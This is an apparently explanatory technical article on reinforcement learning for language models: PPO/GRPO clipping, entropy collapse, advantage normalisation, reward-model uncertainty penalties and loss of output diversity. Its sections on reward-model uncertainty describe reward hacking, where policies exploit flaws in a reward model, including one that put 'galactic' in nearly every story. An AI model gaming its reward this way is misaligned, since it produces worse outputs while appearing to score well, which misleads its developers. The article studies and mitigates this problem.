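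An estimate of improvement from old samples is reliable only for policies close to the one that generated them. Qi and colleagues prove that the true improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus a penalty that grows with the square of the largest change in the model's next-token probabilities. A small update therefore keeps most of the estimated gain, but a large one can make the model worse.

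### The clipped objective

PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, limits the step by clipping. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and let A be the answer's advantage. Each token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

to the objective. The first term, ρA, grows when tokens from good answers become more likely and tokens from bad answers become less likely. The clip function leaves ρ unchanged between the two limits and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. The usual ε is 0.2, which puts the limits at 0.8 and 1.2.

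If A is positive, the contribution rises with ρ up to 1.2 and then stays at 1.2A, where the gradient is zero and the token no longer affects the update. If A is negative, the gradient is zero when ρ is below 0.8. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient for a token that has moved in the wrong direction. If a token from a good answer has fallen to ρ = 0.7, the minimum is 0.7A rather than the clipped 0.8A, so training can still raise it.

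Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability past the limit, but it does not cap the probability. One large update can carry a token well past the limit, and so can updates for other tokens, because all tokens share the model's parameters. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that PPO then provides no gradient to bring the token back. The ratio also starts again from 1 with each new batch, so a token's probability can keep growing over the course of training.

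The limits don't depend on the size of the advantage. A far better answer and a slightly better one both stop gaining probability from a batch once their tokens reach a ratio of 1.2.

### Why rare tokens stop sooner

*DAPO* illustrates the asymmetry with two tokens from good answers. At ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% stops gaining at 1.2%. A token at 90% would stop at 108%, so it never reaches the upper limit, and neither does any token that starts above about 83%. If the rare token rose exactly to the limit in each batch, it would need 22 batches to get from 1% to 50%.

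The limit applies to each token separately, so the probability of a whole answer can rise faster. If ten tokens in an answer each become 20% more likely, the answer becomes about six times as likely. Clipping restricts an answer most when the answer is rare because of one unusual choice, such as a change of approach halfway through a proof. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, found that only about 1% of tokens reached the limits in their training run, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often introduce a new line of reasoning.

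In the *DAPO* experiments, tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, partly because very likely tokens can't reach it. The change in entropy is better evidence that the limit holds back unlikely tokens. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With the usual limits, entropy fell quickly and some groups of answers became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 kept entropy higher. The developers left the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

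Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 36% to 38% when the developers added the higher limit. The complete recipe raised it from 30% to 50%, so most of the gain came from other changes. The effect of the higher limit by itself is hard to judge from this result, because two percentage points is less than one problem and the developers added the techniques one after another.

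### The two limits have opposite effects on entropy

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the same update with and without clipping. Clipping positive updates lowers entropy, and clipping negative ones raises it. Rare tokens are the most likely to reach either clipping limit. The upper limit stops good rare tokens from becoming more likely, and the lower limit stops bad ones from becoming even less likely.

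The proof covers a single small step by a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every token in every context. It also requires one token to have nearly all the probability at each position, about 98.7% for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. Clipping had no such effect when Park and colleagues trained a randomly initialised model, whose probabilities are almost uniform.

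In another experiment, models were trained on random rewards, which contain no information about quality. Entropy still fell with the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, because the upper limit had the larger effect. Clipping can therefore narrow the range of answers a model gives even when the rewards provide no reason to prefer one answer over another.

With real rewards, clipping causes only part of the fall in entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without clipping. The model's entropy was about 0.37 before training. It fell to 0.018 with the usual clipping limits and to 0.067 without clipping.

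### Entropy and covariance

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the change in entropy to a covariance. Let z(a) be the logit of token a, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If an update changes the logits by small amounts Δz(a), each probability π(a) changes by π(a) times the difference between Δz(a) and its average. Substituting this into the formula for entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), gives

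ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a)),

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. In an idealised update, the natural policy gradient, Δz is the step size η times the advantage, so ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A). For the ordinary gradient, *CE-GPPO* (2025) gives the same formula with πA in place of A. Entropy falls when likely tokens have the higher advantages and rises when unlikely ones do.

Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If only the common answer is correct, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, and the covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.9 × 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.198. A natural-gradient step with η = 0.1 should then lower entropy by 0.0198, and an exact calculation shows it falling from 0.325 to 0.306. If only the rare answer is correct, the covariance is −0.198 and entropy rises at first, then falls once the rare answer's probability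 passes 50%. In this example, successful learning ends with low entropy whichever answer is correct.

Jin and colleagues tested how advantages affect entropy by leaving some tokens out of training. Entropy ended at 0.015 without the tokens that had negative advantages and at 0.88 without those that had positive ones.

Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula to training runs without entropy control, R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. It implies that performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a when entropy reaches zero. But Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level with an adjustable entropy bonus, and average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. A model can therefore improve without losing entropy, although the formula may still describe runs without entropy control.

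### Does more entropy mean better answers?

Rare tokens matter for exploration because training can reinforce an approach only if the model samples it. The effect on the final model is less certain. The table shows how Jin and colleagues' models, trained with different limits on the ratio, performed on the five maths benchmarks.

| Lower and upper limits | Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
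| 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.8 and 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 0.72 and 1.2 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 0.88 and 1.2 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

Raising the upper limit increased entropy thirtyfold and made at least one correct answer in 64 more likely, but it slightly lowered average accuracy. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: removing the upper limit raised pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5% but barely changed average accuracy, which went from 38.0% to 38.2%.

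Other experiments found larger benefits. In *CE-GPPO*, raising the upper limit to 1.28 increased the AIME 2024 accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model from 55.3% to 59.7%. The starting model may explain some of the difference. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of popular training techniques, found that a higher limit helped Qwen3 models that had already undergone post-training but slightly harmed the base versions. The base models reached the limits on only about 0.3% of tokens, so there was little to gain from moving them. This explanation doesn't easily fit *DAPO*, which also started from a base model and found a clear effect on entropy.

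Cui and colleagues proposed two methods for the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov stops updates for some of these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code in an open-source training library, Clip-Cov raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score from 38.6% to 40.4%, and KL-Cov raised it to 40.6%. In tests by Jin and colleagues, neither method raised the average score. GRPO and Clip-Cov both averaged 45.0% and KL-Cov averaged 43.5%, though Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both improved pass@64.

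Very low entropy doesn't rule out good answers either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method that drove entropy close to zero early in training still scored 71.0% on MATH500, a set of maths problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Entropy is a better guide to what a model can find in many attempts than to the quality of a single answer.

### Limits that don't depend on the ratio

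The probability ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far outside the usual limits, but only about 1% of the total probability has moved. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is within the limits, though 19% of the total probability has moved.

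DPPO limits the change in probability instead. The table compares where a token from a good answer stops gaining probability under each method, with DPPO's largest permitted change set at 0.2.

| Starting probability | Ratio limit of 1.2 | Ratio limit of 1.28 | Change of at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.128 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

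Qi and colleagues tested whether clipping rare tokens slows learning by removing the limits for tokens with a probability below 10%. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped it up at first, until entropy collapsed and performance dropped. Removing both worked best. Rare tokens in bad answers apparently need looser limits as much as those in good answers do, but *DAPO* loosens only the upper limit, which applies to good answers. In larger experiments on maths problems, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO with a raised upper limit.

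Yao and colleagues replace DPPO's sudden cut-off with a gradual one. The gradient shrinks as a token approaches the limit and reverses beyond it, which pulls the token back. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but sets the limits according to each token's probability. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) penalises the variance of the ratio, which is unrelated to the variance of rewards. This penalty still weighs more heavily on rare tokens, because raising a token's probability from 1% to 2% adds 50 times as much to the variance as raising it from 50% to 51%.

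Removing all limits on policy change can ruin a training run. Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on them. Two methods without such a limit eventually collapsed. Blocking only the updates that cut the probability of a token in a bad answer by 0.5 or more prevented the collapse, though these made up at most 0.5% of all updates. A token has to be likely before its probability can fall that far, so the damage came from large cuts to likely tokens, not from the growth of rare ones.

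Jin and colleagues found that training remained stable without clipping, but they made only four updates per batch. Methods designed to preserve entropy can fail. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the accuracy of a model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500 within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt contributes to training. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the exact effect for rewards of 1 and 0 in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. The prompt's update is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it.

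If one prompt has 1 correct answer out of 16 and another has 8 out of 16, then, other things being equal, the first prompt's update is 23% as large as the second's without the division and 48% as large with it. Prompts with mixed results still have the largest updates, but the division gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight than the plain average does. For a collection of 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises these prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

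Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this is a bias because a prompt's weight should not depend on how much its rewards vary. Their version, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division and so follows the average reward. But the bias can be useful on hard prompts. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

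Dividing by the group's standard deviation can't help when a group contains no correct answer. At a success rate of 5%, this happens in 66% of groups of eight. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that when a correct answer does appear, it still gets too little credit. Its advantage would be √(0.95/0.05), or about 4.4, if it were calculated from the true success rate, but the highest possible value in a group of eight is √7, or about 2.6.

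With graded rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also remove the incentive to take a worthwhile risk. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight score 6. The eighth answer has an advantage of +2.6 if it scores higher and −2.6 if it scores lower, whatever the gap. If it scores 10 or 3 with equal chance, like policy B's, its advantage averages zero. Without the division, its advantage would average +0.44, because its mean score of 6.5 is above 6. If it scored 10 only 45% of the time, its mean of 6.15 would still be above 6, but training with the division would make it less likely.

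The division also favours an answer that usually scores 7 and occasionally 0, so this is not consistent risk aversion. In this example, the result depends on how often an answer beats the others, regardless of the margin. The effect is weaker when the other scores vary, and it doesn't arise with rewards of 1 and 0.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch largely avoids the problem, since all prompts then share one divisor and the size of each gap still matters. It may also make training more stable. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that on easy problems, where nearly all answers are correct, the group's standard deviation became so small that dividing by it made updates too large. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than using the group's average and standard deviation. In *DLER*, where any answer over a length limit received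 zero reward, switching to the batch's standard deviation raised accuracy by about three percentage points at roughly the same answer length.

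## What happens when a reward model's uncertainty is subtracted from its score?

An uncertainty penalty lowers an answer's score when estimates of its reward vary widely, whereas the KL penalty and clipping treat reliable and unreliable scores alike. A moderate uncertainty penalty can raise average quality because the highest scores tend to be too high, but a stronger one rejects good answers merely because they are unusual.

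### Why the highest scores are usually too high

Suppose a reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and quality and error each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores is on average about 2.5 points above the mean, but the answer with that score is only about 1.25 points better than average. Answers whose errors raise their scores are more likely to rank first, so the highest score tends to overestimate the answer's quality.

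Noise of this kind accounts for half of the apparent gain, but true quality still rises as the number of answers grows. Quality falls only if some bad answers get scores that good answers can't match. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and outscores everything else. The best of 10 answers is then an exploit about 1% of the time, and the best of 1,000 about 63% of the time.

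Reward training can find the same flaws and make outputs that exploit them more common. The result is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories, using a reward model learned from human preferences. The Qwen model's score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8, while its reward kept rising. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

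### How much should a penalty subtract?

Some correction is right even for a developer who cares only about the average. If true quality has mean μ and variance v across answers, and a score r has error variance σ², the best estimate of quality under the normal model is

μ + [v / (v + σ²)] (r − μ).

For a given score, the estimate is closer to the mean when the score is less reliable. Suppose μ = 5 and v = 4. A familiar answer scores 6.5 with an error variance of 0.25, and an unusual one scores 9 with an error variance of 4. Their estimated qualities are 6.4 and 7, so the unusual answer is still the better choice.

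Subtracting λ times the error variance from the unusual answer's score gives its estimated quality when λ = 0.5. When λ = 1, its penalised score falls to 5, below the familiar answer's 6.25, and choosing the familiar answer loses about 0.6 points of expected quality. Since the smaller penalty already corrects the bias in the score, the larger one makes training averse to uncertainty. Low scores need to be raised instead. If the unusual answer scored 3, its estimated quality would be 4, but a penalty with λ = 0.5 would lower its score to 1.

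### Penalties from several reward models

Developers don't know the error variance, so they have to estimate it, often by training an ensemble of reward models whose scores can differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: the plain average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

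Suppose five reward models give an ordinary answer 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, and an unusual one 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The unusual answer has the higher average, 7 against 6, but the lower minimum, 5 against 5.8. Its variance is 2, against 0.02 for the ordinary answer, so subtracting λ times the variance from the average ranks the ordinary answer higher once λ exceeds about 0.51.

Part of the variance between reward models can be meaningless, because each has its own arbitrary zero point. Banerjee and colleagues therefore compared the difference between each model's scores for a preferred and a rejected answer, which cancels the zero point. Their ten reward models still disagreed substantially.

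In their 2023 experiments, Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges to compare pairs of answers. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed, and used them either to select a 1.4-billion-parameter model's answers or to train that model.

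In tests that selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, plain averaging and the two penalties all improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, but the penalties did not. In reward training, the penalties reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. In these experiments, penalising uncertain scores therefore allowed the policy to move further from the reference model.

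Agreement between reward models is weak evidence of accuracy if they make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Even the better ensembles did not eliminate overoptimisation, because policies exploited errors that all the members shared.

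Agreement between reward models can be misleading when they share errors. Suppose each score has an error variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from a shared error and 0.2 from errors specific to each model. The variance between members is then about 0.2, but the average of five members has an error variance of 0.84. Banerjee and colleagues' ensemble is especially prone to this problem because its ten members are separate final layers on one shared network.

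### The three-armed bandit

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, use uncertainty to limit how far the policy moves instead of subtracting it from the score. They illustrate this with a bandit, a simplified training problem in which a policy sets the probability of choosing each of a few "arms", which stand for answers. Arm 1 has the lowest true reward, but its estimated reward is so noisy that it may appear to be the best. The estimates for arms 2 and 3 are more reliable.

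In Banerjee and colleagues' simulation of this problem, the starting policy chose all three arms equally often and had an average reward of 1.4833. Policies that ignored the uncertainty did worse than this in 39% of 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, compared with 0.15% for policies that took it into account.

True rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, with error standard deviations of 3.6, 0.12 and 0.12, give almost the same risks. Suppose the estimates are 4, 1.5 and 2. The ordinary method subtracts the average estimate, 2.5, and moves probability in proportion to the difference, so arm 1 gains. The variance-aware method subtracts a weighted average of about 1.75 and then divides by each arm's error variance. This division shrinks arm 1's lead over the weighted average from 2.25 to 0.17 and increases arm 3's from 0.25 to 17.

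The table compares the two methods' true returns, averaged over all possible estimates. The ordinary method can move at most a distance of 0.2 from the starting probabilities, and the variance-aware method has the paper's matching limit. In the lower half of the table, arm 1 has a true reward of 5, which makes it the best arm instead of the worst.

| True rewards | Policy | Average return | Chance of doing worse than the start |
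|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5, 2 | Starting policy | 1.50 | – |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | Ordinary | 1.54 | 39% |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | Variance-aware | 1.57 | 0.16% |
| 5, 1.5, 2 | Starting policy | 2.83 | – |
| 5, 1.5, 2 | Ordinary | 3.18 | 18% |
| 5, 1.5, 2 | Variance-aware | 2.90 | 0.10% |

When arm 1 is bad, the average return is slightly higher with the variance-aware method. When arm 1 is excellent, the method gains only 0.07 instead of 0.35, about four-fifths less. In both cases it is less likely to do worse than the starting policy, so that probability can't be used to tell whether a method has missed an excellent answer.

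### From the bandit to language models

For language models, Banerjee and Gopalan multiply each answer's contribution to the KL penalty by the variance of its estimated reward. They and Banerjee and colleagues state that the best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/(βσ²(y))). This formula leaves out a constant that matters. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp((R(y) − ν) / (βσ²(y)) − 1),

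where ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because σ² differs between answers, ν doesn't cancel.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and both score 2, with variances of 1 and 4 and β = 1. The published formula makes the more reliable answer 4.5 times as likely as the other. If both scored 12, it would make that answer about 8,100 times as likely, although a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The exact optimum makes it about 2.8 times as likely in both cases, so even the correct version makes an uncertain answer less common than an equally good reliable one.

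Banerjee and colleagues tested the weighted penalty on seven combinations of language model and reward model, training 80 policies with each method. The weighted penalty cut the variance in average scores across trained policies by a factor of 2.5 to 9 without a significant change in the mean. The share of policies that did worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5% for GPT-2, but only from 29% to 24% in two other combinations.

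The weighting may not fully explain why the results were more consistent. The ordinary KL penalty had a coefficient of 1, while the weighted one used the estimated variance as its coefficient. For the ensemble that scored GPT-2, this variance averaged more than 4 on test data, so the weighted penalty was probably several times stronger. A stronger ordinary penalty might have made the results just as consistent.

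The revised version of Banerjee and Gopalan's paper, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, largely avoids both problems. Its method, RAPO, subtracts a weighted average from the scores before dividing by the variance, then rescales them to keep the balance with the KL penalty comparable. The researchers trained policies with 20 reward models and judged the results with a separate one. The table gives the share of policies that were no better than the starting model, at the smallest and largest permitted KL divergence.

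| Policy and method | KL limit 0.5 | KL limit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary reward | 15.5% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, reward minus 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary reward | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward minus 0.1 × variance | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0% | 4.7% |

RAPO made failures much rarer for the larger model. But a low failure rate can accompany a large loss of average quality, as in the bandit, so these figures don't show how RAPO affected average quality.

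Banerjee and Gopalan found that subtracting the variance made almost no difference, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. But Banerjee and Gopalan subtracted it from the score of a single reward model, while Coste and colleagues subtracted it from the average score of five. Averaging already removes some of the error, so it may explain much of the improvement Coste and colleagues found.

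Using a poor estimate of uncertainty can be worse than using none. In a bandit simulation in the revised paper, the ordinary method did worse than the starting policy 3.4% of the time. The variance-aware method did so 0.8% of the time with exact variances, 2.3% with variances estimated from five reward models, and 5.2% with variances estimated from only three.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

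Training several reward models takes a lot of compute. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate uncertainty with only one. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for a language model's usual answers to school maths problems. Its predictions are less accurate for answers unlike these, so they use the squared prediction error as the measure of uncertainty. They subtract λ times this error from the reward and select the answer with the highest resulting score.

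The table shows the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model when each rule chose from 512 answers. GSM8K contains school maths problems like those used to train the network, MATH-500 has harder ones, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
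| Lowest penalty, ignoring reward | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

When answers were chosen by reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers to choose from, so adding more lowered accuracy. On the two harder sets, the best rule ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer. This shows how unreliable a reward model can be on unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence that typical answers are good in general, because the reward model they were compared against performed so poorly.

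### Can a penalty tell an excellent answer from an exploit?

A reward model's uncertainty is highest for answers that resemble few of its training examples. An original essay and an answer that exploits the reward model in a new way can both fit this description and receive the same penalty. The scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in the earlier example could belong to either. An experiment has to compare the penalty with the true quality of individual answers to show which ones the penalty removes.

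Yu and colleagues subtract the reward model's uncertainty from its score for some GSM8K problems. In one, the wrong answer with the highest reward among 1,000, which lacked the required format, fell to 996th place after the penalty. In another, the penalty moved a correct answer that followed the format from 976th place to first. More generally, their plots show that the reward model scores some correct answers in the usual format too low and some wrong answers in unusual formats too high.

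The penalty removed some real exploits, but the experiment had no way to reward originality, because an elegant solution to these problems earned no more than a routine one. The paper's theoretical guarantee has a similar limit, because it assumes that true quality doesn't depend on the unfamiliar features of an answer.

A penalty for unfamiliarity seems to help only if it measures unfamiliarity using features relevant to the reward. When Yu and colleagues used the reward model's own features, peak accuracy on GSM8K was 82.1%, compared with 78.9% with no penalty. When they used features from a randomly initialised network instead, peak accuracy was 77.0% to 78.7%, depending on λ.

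The experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Banerjee and Gopalan measure only the overall effect of a penalty. A policy can improve on average and still lose its best unusual answers. The larger reward models that scored the results may also score such answers too low. To count how many good answers each penalty removes in open-ended writing, researchers would need experts to grade answers with uncertain scores, without seeing those scores.

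Developers can also penalise exploits directly. Baldo and colleagues propose a method in which a language model examines 32 recent answers every five training steps, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and describes one. A judge then subtracts 0.5 from an answer's reward for each described habit it contains. At the end of training, story quality was 60.5 on the benchmark, compared with 54.8 without these penalties. The method penalises an unusual answer only if it matches a description, but it can only react to exploits that have already appeared in several answers.

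### Ignorance and disagreement

More data can reduce uncertainty due to ignorance, but not uncertainty due to people wanting different things. If 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, then under the Bradley–Terry model the difference between the answers' rewards is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With enough comparisons, every reward model in an ensemble would learn this difference, and the variance between the models would approach zero even though 40% of raters would still prefer the other answer.

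Even uncertainty that comes from a lack of data can be hard to remove, because the policy keeps finding new kinds of answers. Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model for a counselling task, adding about 15,000 comparisons that targeted patterns an earlier policy had exploited. Training against the new reward model still led to overoptimisation, mostly through different patterns.

Some uncertainty penalties target disagreement among readers rather than the model's lack of knowledge. In six of Banerjee and colleagues' seven combinations, an AI judge gave a range for how much an imagined, diverse population of readers would like a text. A wider range meant a larger variance. A text rated 20 to 90 and one rated 50 to 60 both have a midpoint of 55, but their variances are about 408 and 8. The KL penalty is then 49 times as strong for the more divisive text, and collecting more data would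 not change that.

Reward models can also disadvantage divisive answers without any explicit penalty. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when a reward model learns from raters whose different values it can't observe, it ranks answers by how often they win against the alternatives. In the table below, 60% of raters love a bold answer and 40% dislike it.

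| Answer | Rating from 60% of raters | Rating from 40% of raters | Average rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 60% |
| Inoffensive | 6 | 6 | 6 | 80% |
| Dull | 5 | 5 | 5 | 47% |
| Poor | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13% |

If raters compare all pairs equally often, the inoffensive answer gets the highest reward, even though most raters prefer the bold answer and its average rating is higher. Comparisons don't record how strongly raters feel. The inoffensive answer wins because every rater ranks it first or second, while raters who don't rank the bold answer first rank it last.

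Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution can show that raters are judging by different standards, and a developer can then decide how to respond. Caution makes more sense when the dissatisfied raters object to something dangerous than when they dislike a style of poetry, but a variance penalty treats both cases alike. Applied to the true ratings in the table, the penalty would rank the bold answer below the inoffensive one at any λ above about 0.10.

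### When scores are too close together

Uncertainty penalties can also slow learning by bringing scores closer together. In the earlier example with a mean quality of 5, the unusual answer scored 2.5 points higher than the familiar one before the correction for noise and about 0.6 points higher afterwards. The corrected gap is more accurate but gives a weaker training signal.

Razin and colleagues proved that a weak signal slows training, however accurate the reward model is. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B 49.5% of the time each and answer C 1% of the time, and the true order of quality is B, A, C. One reward model ranks the answers correctly, scoring B 0.501, A 0.500 and C 0. Another scores B 1, C 0.5 and A 0, so it wrongly ranks C above A.

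Under the exact updates that Sinha and colleagues analyse, the logarithm of the ratio of B's probability to A's initially grows at 0.495 times the gap between their rewards. The less accurate reward model therefore shifts probability from A to B 1,000 times as fast as the accurate one. Its mistake about C matters little at this stage because C is rare. The accurate model separates C clearly from the others but barely distinguishes A from B, the two answers the policy usually gives.

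Razin and colleagues also found in experiments that training with a perfectly accurate reward model could give worse results than training with less accurate ones if the accurate model's scores had low variance. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small gaps between scores but enlarges the errors in those scores by the same factor. If a penalty shrinks the real differences between likely answers more than it shrinks the noise, rescaling can't recover the lost signal.

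## How much variety is lost, and how much of it was worth keeping?

Trained language models give much less varied answers than the base models they start from, but reward training causes only part of the loss. In one open model family, the largest drop came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of different wrong answers.

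### Measuring variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from different stages of training. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including maths, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers removed the reasoning that some versions write out before they answer, so the results describe only the final answers.

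The main measure is semantic diversity. A separate network converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers, so it is 0 when all the embeddings are the same. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to calculate an effective number of different answers, from 1 if all 16 answers are the same to 16 if they have nothing in common. Of two further measures, one counts distinct word sequences and the other estimates how often the answers contradict each other.

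These measures can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in one trained model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model's wording varied more, but its stories were more alike. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, the same model's semantic diversity fell by 78%, but its answers contradicted each other almost as much as before. Answers with similar embeddings can therefore express different positions, although the contradictions may also mean that the model is merely inconsistent.

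### Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning

Olmo 3 comes in several lines that share one base model. The Think and Instruct lines both go through three stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Then, in direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. A third line, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

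The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Much of the loss that people attribute to reward optimisation therefore happens before it starts. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct models' examples came from more sources. The Instruct line started its supervised stage from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and training on the broader set of examples reduced that loss to 38%.

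Preference optimisation still matters in the Instruct line, where 28 of the 66 points lost came after supervised fine-tuning. Most of those 28 points were lost to DPO, which is closely related to ordinary reward training and aims for the same KL-penalised optimum. Reinforcement learning can also have a large effect on single tasks. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, it cut the Instruct model's diversity from 0.141 to 0.078, a loss equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

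Reward training may also have caused some of the early loss indirectly. DeepSeek-R1 had been trained at large scale on verifiable rewards before it wrote examples for Olmo 3. If that training narrowed its answers, the Think models would have learned to give narrower answers by imitating it. The study has no model line that learned from equally few teachers without reward training, so it can't separate the effect of using few teachers from the effect of their reward training.

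The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has changed little will keep most of its variety whatever the training method. On GSM8K, the six RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% of problems right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Their accuracy on harder maths and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, also stayed close to the base model's. It is unclear how much variety would survive if reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy to 93%.

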